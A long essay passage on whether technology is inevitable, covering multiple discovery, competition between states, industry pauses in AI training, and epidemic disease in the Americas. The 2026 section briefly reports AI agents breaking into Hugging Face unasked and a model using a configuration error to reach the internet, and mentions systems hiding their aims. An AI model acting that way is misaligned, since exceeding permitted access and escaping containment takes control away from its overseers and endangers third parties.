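Drago's best evidence is the wheel. He answers the defence that the Aztecs had no suitable animals by pointing out that people can push carts and wheelbarrows. The history of the wheelbarrow supports him. The Chinese had it by about the second century CE, but it became common in Europe only around the thirteenth, although Europeans had used carts for more than 4,000 years. People can therefore fail to make a useful device for a very long time even when they have all its parts. Drago's claim that the Incas could have hitched carts to llamas is weaker, because llamas are small and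 Inca roads used stairways on mountains.

Drago concludes from the wheel that civilisations either choose their technological priorities or don't always invent the best technology. Only the second conclusion follows. Nobody knows of an Aztec decision to reject the cart, and a society that never thinks of an invention has not chosen to do without it. The difference matters because Drago wants to show that people can steer technology. If chance determines what gets invented, technological development isn't inevitable, but people have no more control over it than if it were.

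Drago also complains that the essay is unfalsifiable. If Mexico lacked carts in 1492, a determinist can say that it would have had them eventually. This complaint is valid for any version of determinism that sets no time limit, but Barnett and colleagues set one when they write that technologies routinely emerge soon after they become possible. Their example is GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, about two years after enough computing power became available by their estimate. But the ideas and equipment needed for the maser, the microwave forerunner of the laser, had existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them, according to a history that Potter cites in (Roughly) Daily. Potter thinks that waits of this length may be common.

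Drago is also right that the essay's claim narrows partway through, from technology in general to technologies that offer quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. The narrower claim is more plausible, but it depends on competition between societies. The similarities between the Aztecs and the Spanish don't support it, because the two societies developed them without competing with each other.

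His example of deliberate steering is renewable energy. Governments subsidised it for years when it could not compete with coal, and it then became cheap enough to compete. This is good evidence that people can affect when a technology matures and which technologies mature before it. A determinist could still answer that solar power would have become cheap eventually.

Drago argues that people who truly believed an outcome was inevitable would have no need to recruit anyone to bring it about. This argument fails because the essay claims only that the outcome is fixed, not when it will happen, so its authors can consistently try to bring it about sooner.

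Other critics have attacked the idea that individuals cannot matter. One cites Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false and did not report an attack. His decision may have prevented a nuclear war. The example shows that the fate of a civilisation can depend on one person, which refutes the essay's claim that the future course of civilisation is already fixed. But it doesn't show that a different officer would have changed which machines people invented. The same critic says that the essay includes the similarities between the hemispheres and leaves out the differences, and the archaeological evidence supports this.

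Another critic objects that the essay treats humanity's ability to act together as constant. Most past societies could not coordinate across continents, but future ones might. This is a reason to lower r, the probability that the old mechanism still operates, in the formula for the strength of an analogy. History therefore cannot establish inevitability by itself, but the objection is not evidence that better coordination will come in time to affect any particular technology.

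Chinese rulers kept the methods of silk production from spreading west for several centuries, even though silk was immensely valuable, until silkworm eggs reached the Byzantine Empire in the 550s. The essay would count this as a delay, but for people who lived and died during those centuries, it had the same effect as permanent prevention.

### The evidence on multiple discovery

The other half of the Mechanize argument has a long academic history. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed nearly 150 discoveries and inventions made independently by two or more people. Merton (1961), in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, used a list of more than 260. He called a discovery made once a singleton and one made several times a multiple, and he argued that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples. Merton (1963) observed that scientists, lawyers,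 inventors, Marxists and anti-Marxists had repeatedly pointed out multiple discovery, which makes the idea itself a multiple.

Many discoveries have only one known discoverer, an obvious objection to the idea that independent invention is common. According to the historian John Hedley Brooke, Merton replied that others would have made most of these discoveries independently if the first discoverer had not forestalled them. Once Darwin had published, for example, nobody could discover natural selection independently. Scientists' anxiety about being first suggests that they expect rivals to be close behind.

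Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century chemist and physicist, provides a better test because he left much of his work unpublished, so other scientists could not have learned of it. *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts Merton's point that they made many of the same discoveries anyway. Still, Cavendish worked on central questions about electricity and gases, which many able people were studying.

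Merton thought that discoveries depend on what a society does. His 1963 paper, *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, calls them "virtually inevitable" under two conditions. The necessary knowledge and tools must have accumulated, and enough investigators must be focused on the problem. Both social needs and research funders can direct that focus.

### What chance alone would produce

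Frequent multiples, in which several people make the same discovery independently, do not prove that discoveries are inevitable. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed why in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) by imagining 1,000 blindfolded men, each reaching at random for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. Chance alone would lead several men to some apples and none to others.

The Poisson distribution describes this situation. If people make each possible discovery m times on average, the probability that they make a given one exactly k times is

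P(k) = mᵏe⁻ᵐ / k!

In Price's orchard there is one man per apple, so m = 1. Then P(0) = e⁻¹, or about 37%, and P(1) is the same. The remaining 26% of possible discoveries are made more than once. Historians can see only the 63% that somebody made, so they would find that about 42% of known discoveries (26 out of 63) were multiples. They might conclude that discovery is inevitable, even though more than a third of the possible discoveries had never been made.

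The result depends heavily on m:

| Average number of times (m) | Never made | Made once | Made more than once | Multiples among discoveries made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 5% | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% |

Price compared his orchard model with Merton's list, which had 179 discoveries made twice, 51 made three times and 17 made four times. The model gives 184, 61 and 15. The fit is close partly because Price chose 1,000 apples. The ratio of triples to doubles doesn't depend on the number of apples. In the model it equals m/3, so Merton's figures give an m of about 0.85. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton later fitted the same distribution to a larger collection and also attributed the pattern to chance.

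The model has two weaknesses. First, news of a discovery stops other people from looking, which lowers the recorded number of discoverers. Second, some discoveries are easier to make than others. Merton's list has 14 discoveries made five or more times, but the model predicts about four. The excess suggests that some discoveries attracted far more searchers than others. Even with an average of one discoverer per discovery, a few discoveries could then have been nearly certain and many very unlikely.

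### Which discoveries have a backup

Lists of multiple discoveries leave out discoveries made only once, so they cannot show how often independent discovery happens. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects studies that can be used to estimate the rate. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said someone had published their result first at least once in their careers. Only 1.2% said it had happened to their current project, which suggests a risk of about 2.5% per project. A study of structural biology, where researchers deposit protein models before publication, found two or more teams working independently on 2.9% of proteins. Between 1998 and 2014, formal disputes over who invented first affected only about 0.02% of successful US patent applications.

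Clancy then asks what would happen if a scientist abandoned an idea. If someone else has a 2–3% chance of publishing it each year, the chance that it remains unpublished after twenty years is 54–67%. With a 10% annual chance of publication, that falls to 12%. These figures assume that the annual chance stays constant, which Clancy admits may be wrong.

The rate of independent discovery for important ideas seems to be nearer the higher figure. In the protein study, papers on structures that several teams had found received 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for other papers. More researchers also worked on proteins that looked important in advance. This reconciles Clancy's low rates with Potter's conclusion that multiple invention was extremely common, since Potter studied the history of notable inventions and Clancy studied ordinary papers and patents. It also implies that a discovery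 is most likely to depend on one person when nobody recognises its importance beforehand.

Wars have produced smaller versions of the separation between the hemispheres. During the First World War, scientists' citations of work from the enemy side fell 85% from pre-war levels. Clancy describes a study of article titles which found that the two sides' research topics drifted further apart with every year of fighting. In the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole fields that Americans had barely entered. When contact resumed, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem that had stumped him for twenty years to a Soviet colleague and learned that scientists there had worked extensively on such problems. Soviet and American mathematicians had started from the same textbooks and had been apart for only a few decades. Clancy concludes that the main lines of science would probably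 survive the loss of any one contributor, but the details would not.

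## Competition as a pressure to adopt

Contact makes other societies' technology matter, because societies in contact can undersell or conquer one another. Before 1492, no Aztec ruler had to worry that the Spanish had iron and carts. Allan Dafoe argued in 2015 that this competitive pressure explains much of what looks like technology following its own logic. His mechanism is military-economic selection, in which societies that adopt a useful technology outcompete those that do not, so the technology spreads.

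### How the mechanism works

Suppose gunsmiths offer cannon to several neighbouring kingdoms. At first each king can buy or refuse for purely local reasons, such as a taste for novelties or nobles who despise gunners. But if one king buys cannon and they work, he can knock down his neighbours' walls and take their land and taxes. The neighbours must then buy cannon too, or lose territory until he absorbs them. After a century or two, every surviving kingdom has cannon, including those whose people never wanted them.

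The historian Lynn White wrote in 1962 that a new device merely opens a door and compels nobody to enter. Dafoe accepted this in his 80,000 Hours interview but added that military and economic competition forces people through the door. He described selection as working in layers, where psychology and culture affect what people try locally, and competition limits which ways of life can keep their resources. In his thesis he placed the natural environment as a layer above both, since a society can win its wars and still use up the land it lives on.

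Dafoe illustrated the quarrel between determinists and constructivists with an imaginary science of waves. Some researchers explain waves by the wind, and others by rocks thrown into the water. Another has travelled the world and found that the water is always highest when the moon is overhead and lowest when it is at the horizon. The others dismiss this "Moon determinism" because nobody can say how the moon would pull on water. Dafoe thinks they would be wrong to ignore such a robust pattern, although the missing explanation is a fair challenge. In his own theory, competition is the explanation, as gravity is for the tides. The evidence for long-run historical trends is weaker than the evidence for tides, however, because anyone can check the tides every day, while most of the great trends in history have happened only once.

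The theory helps explain why scholars disagree. A historian who reads five years of a ministry's papers will find people with ideas and interests arguing over decisions, but probably no invasion, whereas wars are common over five centuries. Much of the pressure also works through anticipation, which Dafoe calls vicarious selection. Aircraft designers test wings in a wind tunnel to avoid crashing planes, and a government may similarly modernise its army because it can imagine losing a war. Dafoe admits that an opponent could say the same government acted from an ideology of military greatness, which makes the theory hard to test in a country that has not been attacked.

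Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, objected that Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, so fear of invasion can hardly explain its housing policy. Dafoe conceded that military competition has declined and that the world now has more of a common culture. But he pointed to the local electricity systems that Hughes studied, which he said suited British ideas of democracy and lasted until the Second World War made them too costly. His date is wrong, because Parliament ordered a national grid in 1926 and most of it was running by the mid-1930s. The First World War contributed to the change by exposing how poorly the local stations could supply industry.

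### Rival crowns in the Atlantic

João II of Portugal refused to fund Columbus's voyage in about 1485. His advisers thought, correctly, that Columbus had greatly underestimated the distance to Asia. Advisers to Isabella of Castile and Ferdinand of Aragon reached the same view, and Columbus's brother sought funding in England and France. Early in 1492 Isabella and Ferdinand refused again, then changed their minds within days. According to the biography attributed to Columbus's son, a royal official named Luis de Santángel persuaded Isabella that the risk was small and that she would regret refusing if Columbus succeeded for another prince. Columbus needed only one court's backing, so Portugal's refusal could not stop the voyage.

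On his way home in March 1493, Columbus stopped in Lisbon, where João claimed the new lands under an earlier treaty and began to prepare a fleet. Spain and Portugal negotiated instead of fighting, and in the Treaty of Tordesillas they set the line between their claims 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands, with Portugal to the east. They mostly kept to the agreement and settled a later dispute over the Spice Islands with a second treaty in 1529. Rivals can therefore agree to limit their competition, at least when there are two of them and each mainly wants the other to stay away.

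The treaty did not bind anyone else. Henry VII of England sent John Cabot across the Atlantic in 1497. Francis I of France sent expeditions in 1524 and 1534 and, according to a famous story, asked to see the clause in Adam's will that excluded him from the division of the world. The Dutch were in revolt against Spain when they founded their West India Company in 1621, and in 1628 its ships captured a Spanish silver fleet.

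All this fits Dafoe's account, except that the process was very slow. England founded its first lasting colony 115 years after Columbus sailed, and no rival conquered it in the meantime. English privateers could steal Spanish silver without settling anywhere. The silver didn't secure Spain's position either. Philip II spent it on wars in Europe and defaulted on his debts several times. Prussia later became a great power with almost no overseas possessions. A European ruler could stay out of the Americas for generations without much visible harm, but a ruler without artillery would soon have lost his fortresses.

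Native societies in North America had less time to adopt guns. In the 1640s the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, bought large numbers of guns from Dutch traders. Their rivals the Wendat traded with the French, who sold guns mainly to converts to Christianity. By 1649 the Haudenosaunee had broken up the Wendat confederacy. Epidemics had already killed about half of the Wendat, so guns were only part of the cause.

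### The end of the Ming voyages

Between 1405 and 1433 the Chinese admiral Zheng He led seven expeditions into the Indian Ocean, some of which reached East Africa. The largest carried more than 20,000 men, while Columbus had about 90 in 1492. The voyages brought the Ming emperors tribute and prestige, but they were expensive, and many officials resented both the cost and the court eunuchs who ran them. The court was also more worried about the Mongols, who captured an emperor in 1449, and it sent no more fleets after 1433.

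If the Ming court refused an admiral, he had no other Chinese court to approach. Diamond used this contrast with Europe to explain why Europeans crossed the oceans and the Chinese did not. China also had no rival at sea to punish it for ending its voyages. When Portuguese ships caused trouble off the southern coast in 1521 and 1522, Chinese warships drove them away. A European navy first defeated China in the Opium War of 1839–42, four centuries after the last voyage and almost two hundred years after the Ming dynasty fell. Dafoe's mechanism may still be correct over that span, but a penalty that comes four centuries later puts no pressure on the people making the decision.

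### Hoffman's tournament

The economic historian Philip Hoffman, in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015), modelled rivalry of the European kind as a tournament. Two rulers compete for a prize worth P, such as a province or a reputation for glory. They choose amounts of military effort, z₁ and z₂, which cost them c₁ and c₂ per unit. Each ruler's chance of winning equals that ruler's share of the total effort, so the first ruler chooses z₁ to maximise

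P·z₁/(z₁ + z₂) − c₁z₁

The best choice satisfies P·z₂/(z₁ + z₂)² = c₁, and the second ruler's satisfies P·z₁/(z₁ + z₂)² = c₂. Adding the two equations gives the total effort:

z₁ + z₂ = P/(c₁ + c₂)

Suppose the prize is worth 90, and each unit of effort costs the first ruler 1 and the second ruler 2. Total effort is then 90/3 = 30. The first ruler supplies 20 units and the second supplies 10, so each spends 20. The first wins two times in three and expects to gain 60 − 20 = 40, while the second expects to gain 30 − 20 = 10. If both rulers find a way to raise troops and taxes at half the cost, total effort doubles to 60.

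Hoffman argues that Europe led in gunpowder weapons because its rulers fought often, spent heavily, and learned from each war which guns, ships and forts worked. In his model, rulers competing for a prize must also pay a fixed cost for such things as shipyards and a permanent army. If that cost is high enough to keep the weaker ruler out, as in a region that one power dominates, the stronger ruler can hold the prize with little effort and has little reason to improve anything.

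Agreements to compete less are attractive in this model but hard to keep. If the two rulers halve their efforts to 10 and 5, their chances stay the same and each saves 10. But if the first ruler keeps the promise, the second can secretly raise its effort from 5 to about 11, which increases its expected gain from 20 to about 25.

The model takes the size of the prize as given. European kings valued glory and usually kept their thrones after losing a war, while Ming officials saw little of value overseas. Competition can make people pursue a prize harder, but only if they already agree that it is worth having.

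### Tokugawa Japan

Dafoe looked for a society that had deliberately resisted competitive pressure, and chose Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1868. He said the shoguns restored a feudal order with the samurai at the top and "uninvented" firearms by gathering everyone who could make guns in one place and paying them not to, until the skill was lost. This lasted about two hundred years. In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with four American warships, two of them steamers, to open Japan to trade. He said he would return with more ships, and did so in 1854. Fifteen years of upheaval led to the Meiji Restoration, and the new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. Wiblin added that Japan could resist for so long only because it was an island.

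The claim that Japan gave up guns is mostly wrong. Noel Perrin, a professor of English, told a similar story in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) to encourage people who hoped to abandon nuclear weapons. *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009), by the historian David Howell, describes a countryside with plenty of guns, which farmers used against animals that raided their crops. Lords kept arsenals, and samurai studied at gunnery schools. The shoguns did restrict gunmaking, and after they put down a rebellion in 1638, Japan had no large war for more than two centuries. Its gunsmiths kept making matchlocks long after European armies had stopped using them. In 1841, after news of the Opium War and twelve years before Perry arrived, the gunnery expert Takashima Shūhan demonstrated European methods to the shogun's officials.

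Japan therefore fell behind in firearms without renouncing them, which makes it a much weaker example of a people choosing against a technology than Dafoe supposes. His mechanism still holds fairly well, because a country with no wars to fight had little reason to improve its guns, as Hoffman's model implies.

Events in Japan after Perry's visit also support the explanation that competition drives adoption. British and other Western ships bombarded two domains, Satsuma and Chōshū, in 1863 and 1864. Both had wanted to expel the foreigners, but they instead bought Western rifles and in 1868 led the overthrow of the shogunate, which had been modernising its own army. Competition within Japan and the threat from outside both spread the new weapons. Competition doesn't explain everything the new rulers adopted, such as a constitution that borrowed heavily from Prussia's.

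Dafoe says that few cases isolate the effect of competition this clearly, since societies also copy neighbours they admire. This case may also be atypical, because most societies face less one-sided pressure than a fleet of warships anchored near the capital.

### Technologies that people held back

People sometimes seem to leave a valuable technology alone for a long time despite competitive pressure to adopt it. Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, collected examples in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), including nuclear power, geoengineering, gene drives (which spread a chosen gene through a wild population), human cloning, and vaccines against group A streptococcus, which American regulators kept out of human trials for decades. Many of these had obvious economic or medical value.

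The list shows that restraint is common. But an entry counts against Dafoe's argument only if it would have given its user a large advantage over a competitor who went without. A country that delays a vaccine loses lives, but its neighbours don't gain the power to take its territory.

Biological weapons come closer to a real test of the tournament model. The United States renounced them in 1969, and the convention that bans them came into force in 1975 with no system of inspection. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992. The United States did not restart its own programme. It already had nuclear weapons, and germs are slow, hard to aim and liable to infect the army that uses them. The case therefore supports both sides, since the Soviet Union cheated, as the model would suggest, but the United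 States did not suffer for staying out.

Human cloning is a purer case of restraint. Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep in 1996, and Chinese scientists announced cloned monkeys in 2018, yet no one has shown that they have cloned a person. Dozens of countries ban human cloning, though there is no binding global treaty against it. A state that cloned its best scientists would wait more than twenty years to benefit, and few governments plan that far ahead. Revulsion seems to have been enough to stop a technology whose rewards are distant and uncertain, but it might not stop one whose rewards are quick and large. Nuclear arms control deals with rewards of that kind, but it began only after the weapons existed.

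### Changing the order of arrival

People who doubt that they can stop a technology may still try to ensure that something protective arrives first. This strategy is called differential technological development, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2002. Dafoe's example in the 80,000 Hours interview is the seatbelt, which doesn't need a combustion engine and so could have been ready before cars became common. A vaccine developed ahead of an expected disease would be another example. Another approach is to make a safer substitute, such as solar power, cheap enough to displace the dangerous technology.

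Dafoe considers the idea very important but doubts that it can work often. Someone has to identify two feasible paths when a little effort could still determine which one is taken. Knowing even one feasible next step is valuable enough to build a business on, so other people are probably already looking for it. The person must then predict the consequences of each path, including the later technologies it would lead to, and forecasters have a poor record at this.

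Dafoe warns that work on making AI safer may change little if the market would have produced the same results anyway. Researchers worried about the safety of advanced AI helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The method made chatbots much more useful, so companies would have wanted it anyway, and Dafoe suggests that without the safety researchers it might have come two years later. Wiblin replies that the choice is less binary than this implies, because companies already put some effort into making AI do as it is told and the aim is to add more. Dafoe agrees that this work is a good bet overall, but he would direct the extra effort to problems that today's products give companies no reason to solve in time, such as a future system that hides its real aims.

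His advice follows from his theory. Competition pushes firms and states to invest in whatever helps them win now, so an outsider's effort makes the most difference on work that nobody expects to bring them an advantage.

### The pauses of 2026

AI companies are now finding out how much they can hold back without falling behind their competitors. In July 2026, during a test at OpenAI, a swarm of AI agents (programs that act on their own over many steps) broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, though nobody had asked them to. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused work on training its most advanced models and moved resources to safety.

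On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, called for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he cited the July attack and the growing use of AI to build its successors. He warned that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom and proposed three steps, each involving a wider circle of rivals. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what other companies did. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democracies would seek agreement with authoritarian states. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

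In Hoffman's terms, Amodei asked the contestants to all reduce their efforts together and have evaluators catch anyone who cheated. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk supported the idea but thought research itself was unlikely to slow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He suggested companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public.

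Others distrusted the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the industry's request for an exemption from antitrust law a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. He also argued that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes what the market rewards. This is compatible with Dafoe's theory, in which competition spreads whatever gives an advantage, but laws can change what does.

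The two governments that matter most, those of the United States and China, were unhelpful. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold China back.

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after one of them used a configuration error to reach the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days.

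On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments. The companies promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, outside auditors and an independent board committee. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement, although Trump called it "morally binding".

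Anthropic has since gone further on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed a law that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It had done so to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its makers intend), not because an incident had forced it to.

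The delay is evidence that a leading company will accept some loss, but only a small one. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company can wait six weeks without necessarily losing its place. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original schedule, and that the company kept releasing products throughout the autumn. OpenAI's pauses are even weaker evidence about competition, because OpenAI was repairing systems that had failed.

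Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Amodei wants Congress to make every company wait 60 to 90 days, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The difference roughly indicates how much longer a company is willing to wait when its rivals must wait too.

Amodei still regards a complete stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. This is an example of what Dafoe calls vicarious selection, in which fear of a rival has the same effect as an actual rival. The argument also suits Amodei's company, Anthropic, which wants to keep building AI. Dafoe has a similar interest because he works for Google DeepMind, although he published his theory before he joined. thezvi points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's own racing induces others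 to race.

Amodei answers that competition can also spread good practices, in what he calls a race to the top. He says that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies become much more interested in it. This is plausible for practices that are cheap or popular with staff. Slowing down is expensive and hard for outsiders to see, so companies probably won't do it without a law.

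Ya Libnan notes that there was no such law eleven weeks after the September essay. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that only large companies can afford to follow. A federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities in early February 2027. On 3 December officials met the accord's signatories, who agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a first board review by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of these commitments limits how fast a company may train its next model, and no Chinese company has signed the accord.

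## Imported disease in the Americas

Disease is the part of the American episode that looks most like a process outside human control. Smallpox arrived without anyone deciding to admit it, whereas a ruler could choose whether to buy cannon, even if choosing wrongly meant losing his kingdom. The sailors who carried smallpox across the ocean neither planned nor understood its effects, and it killed people who had never seen a European. Many historians now think the size of the disaster depended heavily on how the colonisers treated the people who survived each epidemic, though earlier historians often described it as independent of human choices.

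### The diseases and their routes

Smallpox reached the Americas 26 years after Columbus did. Most adult Spaniards had already had it as children and were immune. A patient stops being infectious about five weeks after catching it, which is roughly how long Columbus took to cross from the Canary Islands. The virus could therefore usually cross only if one susceptible passenger infected another during the voyage.

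Smallpox reached Hispaniola in 1518 and Mexico by 1520. In the late 1520s, several years before Pizarro captured Atahualpa, an epidemic spread through the Inca empire. It probably killed the emperor Huayna Capac, whose sons then fought the war of succession. Jones (2003), in *Virgin Soils Revisited*, identifies this epidemic as smallpox, though other historians find the descriptions too vague to be sure. Measles reached Mexico in 1531, and influenza and typhus followed. Malaria and yellow fever came from Africa with the slave trade. *Ancient viral genomes reveal introduction of human pathogenic viruses into Mexico* reports genetic evidence that slave ships brought other viruses too.

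Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019), in *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*, collected estimates of how many people single epidemics killed, with some from the Old World for comparison:

| Place | Date | Disease | Share of the population killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 1520 | Smallpox | 30–50% |
| Mexico | 1545–48 | Cocoliztli (cause uncertain) | 80% |
| Inca lands | 1585–91 | Smallpox and measles | 30–60% |
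| North-western United States | 1830–40 | Malaria | 87% |
| Europe | 1347–51 | Plague | 30–50% |
| Iceland | 1707–09 | Smallpox | 20–25% |

Historians disagree about how deadly even the best-documented American epidemic was, the smallpox of 1520 in Mexico. Francis Brooks argued that it was as mild there as in Europe, and that Franciscan friars had created a myth of mass death. McCaa points out in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* that if Brooks were right, the case for similar disasters elsewhere would be much weaker. But accounts in Nahuatl, the language of the Aztecs, support the traditional view that many people died. They describe so many people falling ill at once that some starved because nobody could feed them.

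### Why they travelled mostly one way

Koch and colleagues give the usual explanation, which is that most of these diseases came from farm animals, of which the Americas had few.

This explanation works well for measles, which descends from a cattle virus. It works less well for smallpox, whose closest relatives infect camels and African gerbils, or for plague, which is a disease of wild rodents. Crowding is also only part of the explanation. Measles dies out unless several hundred thousand people live in regular contact, but central Mexico had enough people to sustain it. Europe, Asia and Africa together had more people and more kinds of animal in contact with one another, so a new disease had more chances to start and spread there.

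Disease existed in the Americas before 1492. Jones cites skeletons that show tuberculosis and widespread malnutrition. Syphilis probably travelled from the Americas to Europe, since Europe's first recorded epidemic of it broke out in 1495, but it killed far fewer people than smallpox did.

### Estimating the loss

Nobody counted the people of the Americas in 1492. The first thorough census of central Mexico dates from 1568, almost fifty years after Cortés landed, so scholars have to work backwards. Some multiply the number of tribute payers by an assumed household size. Others count the houses in a ruined town and guess how many people lived in them at the same time.

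In the 1930s, the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber estimated that 8.4 million people lived in the Americas before European contact. Colin Clark's 1967 review of the literature gave about 40 million, and in 1992 the geographer William Denevan estimated 54 million. The anthropologist Henry Dobyns estimated as many as 112 million.

The estimates differ mainly in how they treat deaths before anyone kept records. Kroeber made little allowance for them. Dobyns assumed that epidemics had already killed over 95% of the people and multiplied the later counts accordingly, so his total can't serve as evidence for that death rate.

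Koch and colleagues gathered 119 published population estimates for seven regions and summed them across regions in every possible combination. The median total was 60.5 million people, and the middle half of the totals fell between 44.8 and 78.2 million. They did not rate the estimates by quality, so the result depends on which estimates scholars have published, and the range does not account for errors that many of those scholars shared. For 1600, they found too few regional estimates to repeat the method, so they used the median of previously published totals, 6 million.

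If 6 million is right, the fall depends on the starting figure as follows:

| Estimate | Population in 1492 | Fall by 1600 |
|---|---|---|
| Kroeber | 8.4 million | 29% |
| Clark | 40 million | 85% |
| Denevan | 54 million | 89% |
| Koch and colleagues | 60.5 million | 90% |
| Dobyns | 112 million | 95% |

Few researchers now accept either extreme. Clark's and Dobyns's figures give similar percentage declines, but Dobyns's loss is about three times as large, at 106 million people compared with 34 million. These numbers measure the fall in population, not the number of people killed by disease. Nearly everyone alive in 1492 would have died within a century anyway, and part of the fall comes from births that didn't happen.

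### The virgin-soil thesis

A virgin-soil epidemic is one that strikes a population with no previous exposure to the disease. The historian Alfred Crosby, who popularized the term in 1976, called such populations "immunologically almost defenseless". The phrase suggests that most native people would have died no matter who made the crossing or how the newcomers behaved. Jones complains that later writers, including Diamond, reduced Crosby's argument to the claim that native people had no immunity. Crosby himself had stressed hunger, social chaos and the lack of exposure in childhood.

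"No immunity" can mean that native people lacked inherited resistance, which Europeans had supposedly gained because those most vulnerable to each disease had died young. Jones doubts that there was time for this. Smallpox and measles probably reached Europe only in the second or third century, which is recent for natural selection. A study in India found that children with type A blood were much more likely than others to catch smallpox and die of it, but nearly all Native Americans have type O, which should have protected them. Immunologists who tested isolated peoples in the Amazon found normal responses to measles and to several vaccines.

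A better-supported idea is that native people were too genetically similar to one another. Measles can adapt to one person's immune system and then do more damage to the next person if their immune systems are similar. Jones considers this explanation plausible but speculative, and it may remain so because five centuries of contact and intermarriage have left very few unexposed populations to study.

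"No immunity" can also mean that nobody had yet had the disease. Surviving smallpox or measles usually protects a person for life. In European cities most people caught both in childhood, when measles is milder, so during an outbreak plenty of adults were immune and could nurse the sick and bring in the harvest. In a village where nobody had been exposed before, everyone could fall ill in the same fortnight.

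Iceland is the best test of how much lack of exposure matters by itself, because neither American genes nor conquest can explain the deaths there. Smallpox returned to the island in 1707 after a long absence and killed about 18,000 of its 50,000 people, according to Jones, though Koch and colleagues give a lower share. Lack of exposure was therefore enough to kill between a fifth and slightly more than a third of the population, well below nine-tenths.

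### How many epidemics it would take

The calculation here illustrates whether a series of such disasters could add up to a 90% fall in population. It ignores births at first.

Epidemiologists describe how contagious a disease is by its reproduction number, R, the average number of people whom one patient infects when everyone is susceptible. If people mix evenly and nothing checks the epidemic, the share of the population that catches the disease, z, satisfies

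z = 1 − e⁻ᴿᶻ

Most estimates of R for smallpox are between 3.5 and 6. With R = 5, z is about 0.99, so almost everyone catches it. If 30% of those infected die, one epidemic leaves about 70% of the population alive. Six such epidemics leave 0.7⁶, or 12%, and seven leave 0.7⁷, or 8%. A fall of more than 90% therefore takes seven epidemics of this severity, or fewer combined with other causes of death.

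Gresham College puts the death rate for each epidemic at 20 to 50% of the population. Killing nine-tenths of the people would take eleven epidemics at 20%, but only four at 50%.

Koch and colleagues make a similar calculation with eight diseases that each kill 30%, and get a loss of about 95%. Their list is generous because it includes pneumonia, which Jones says was already in the Americas; scarlet fever, which seldom killed on that scale; and malaria and yellow fever, which mosquitoes could not easily spread in the cool highlands where many Mexicans and Andeans lived. Repeated smallpox outbreaks could not have killed as many people as seven different diseases, because smallpox survivors were immune. If smallpox came back when 40% of the people had been born since the last outbreak, it would infect only that 40% and kill about 12% of the population.

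Births make a 90% decline even harder to reach. Suppose seven severe epidemics strike over a century, and the population grows by 1% a year between them. That growth multiplies the survivors by about 2.7, so 22% of the original number remain instead of 8%. If hunger and overwork instead make the population shrink by 1% a year between epidemics, only 3% remain, less than a seventh as many.

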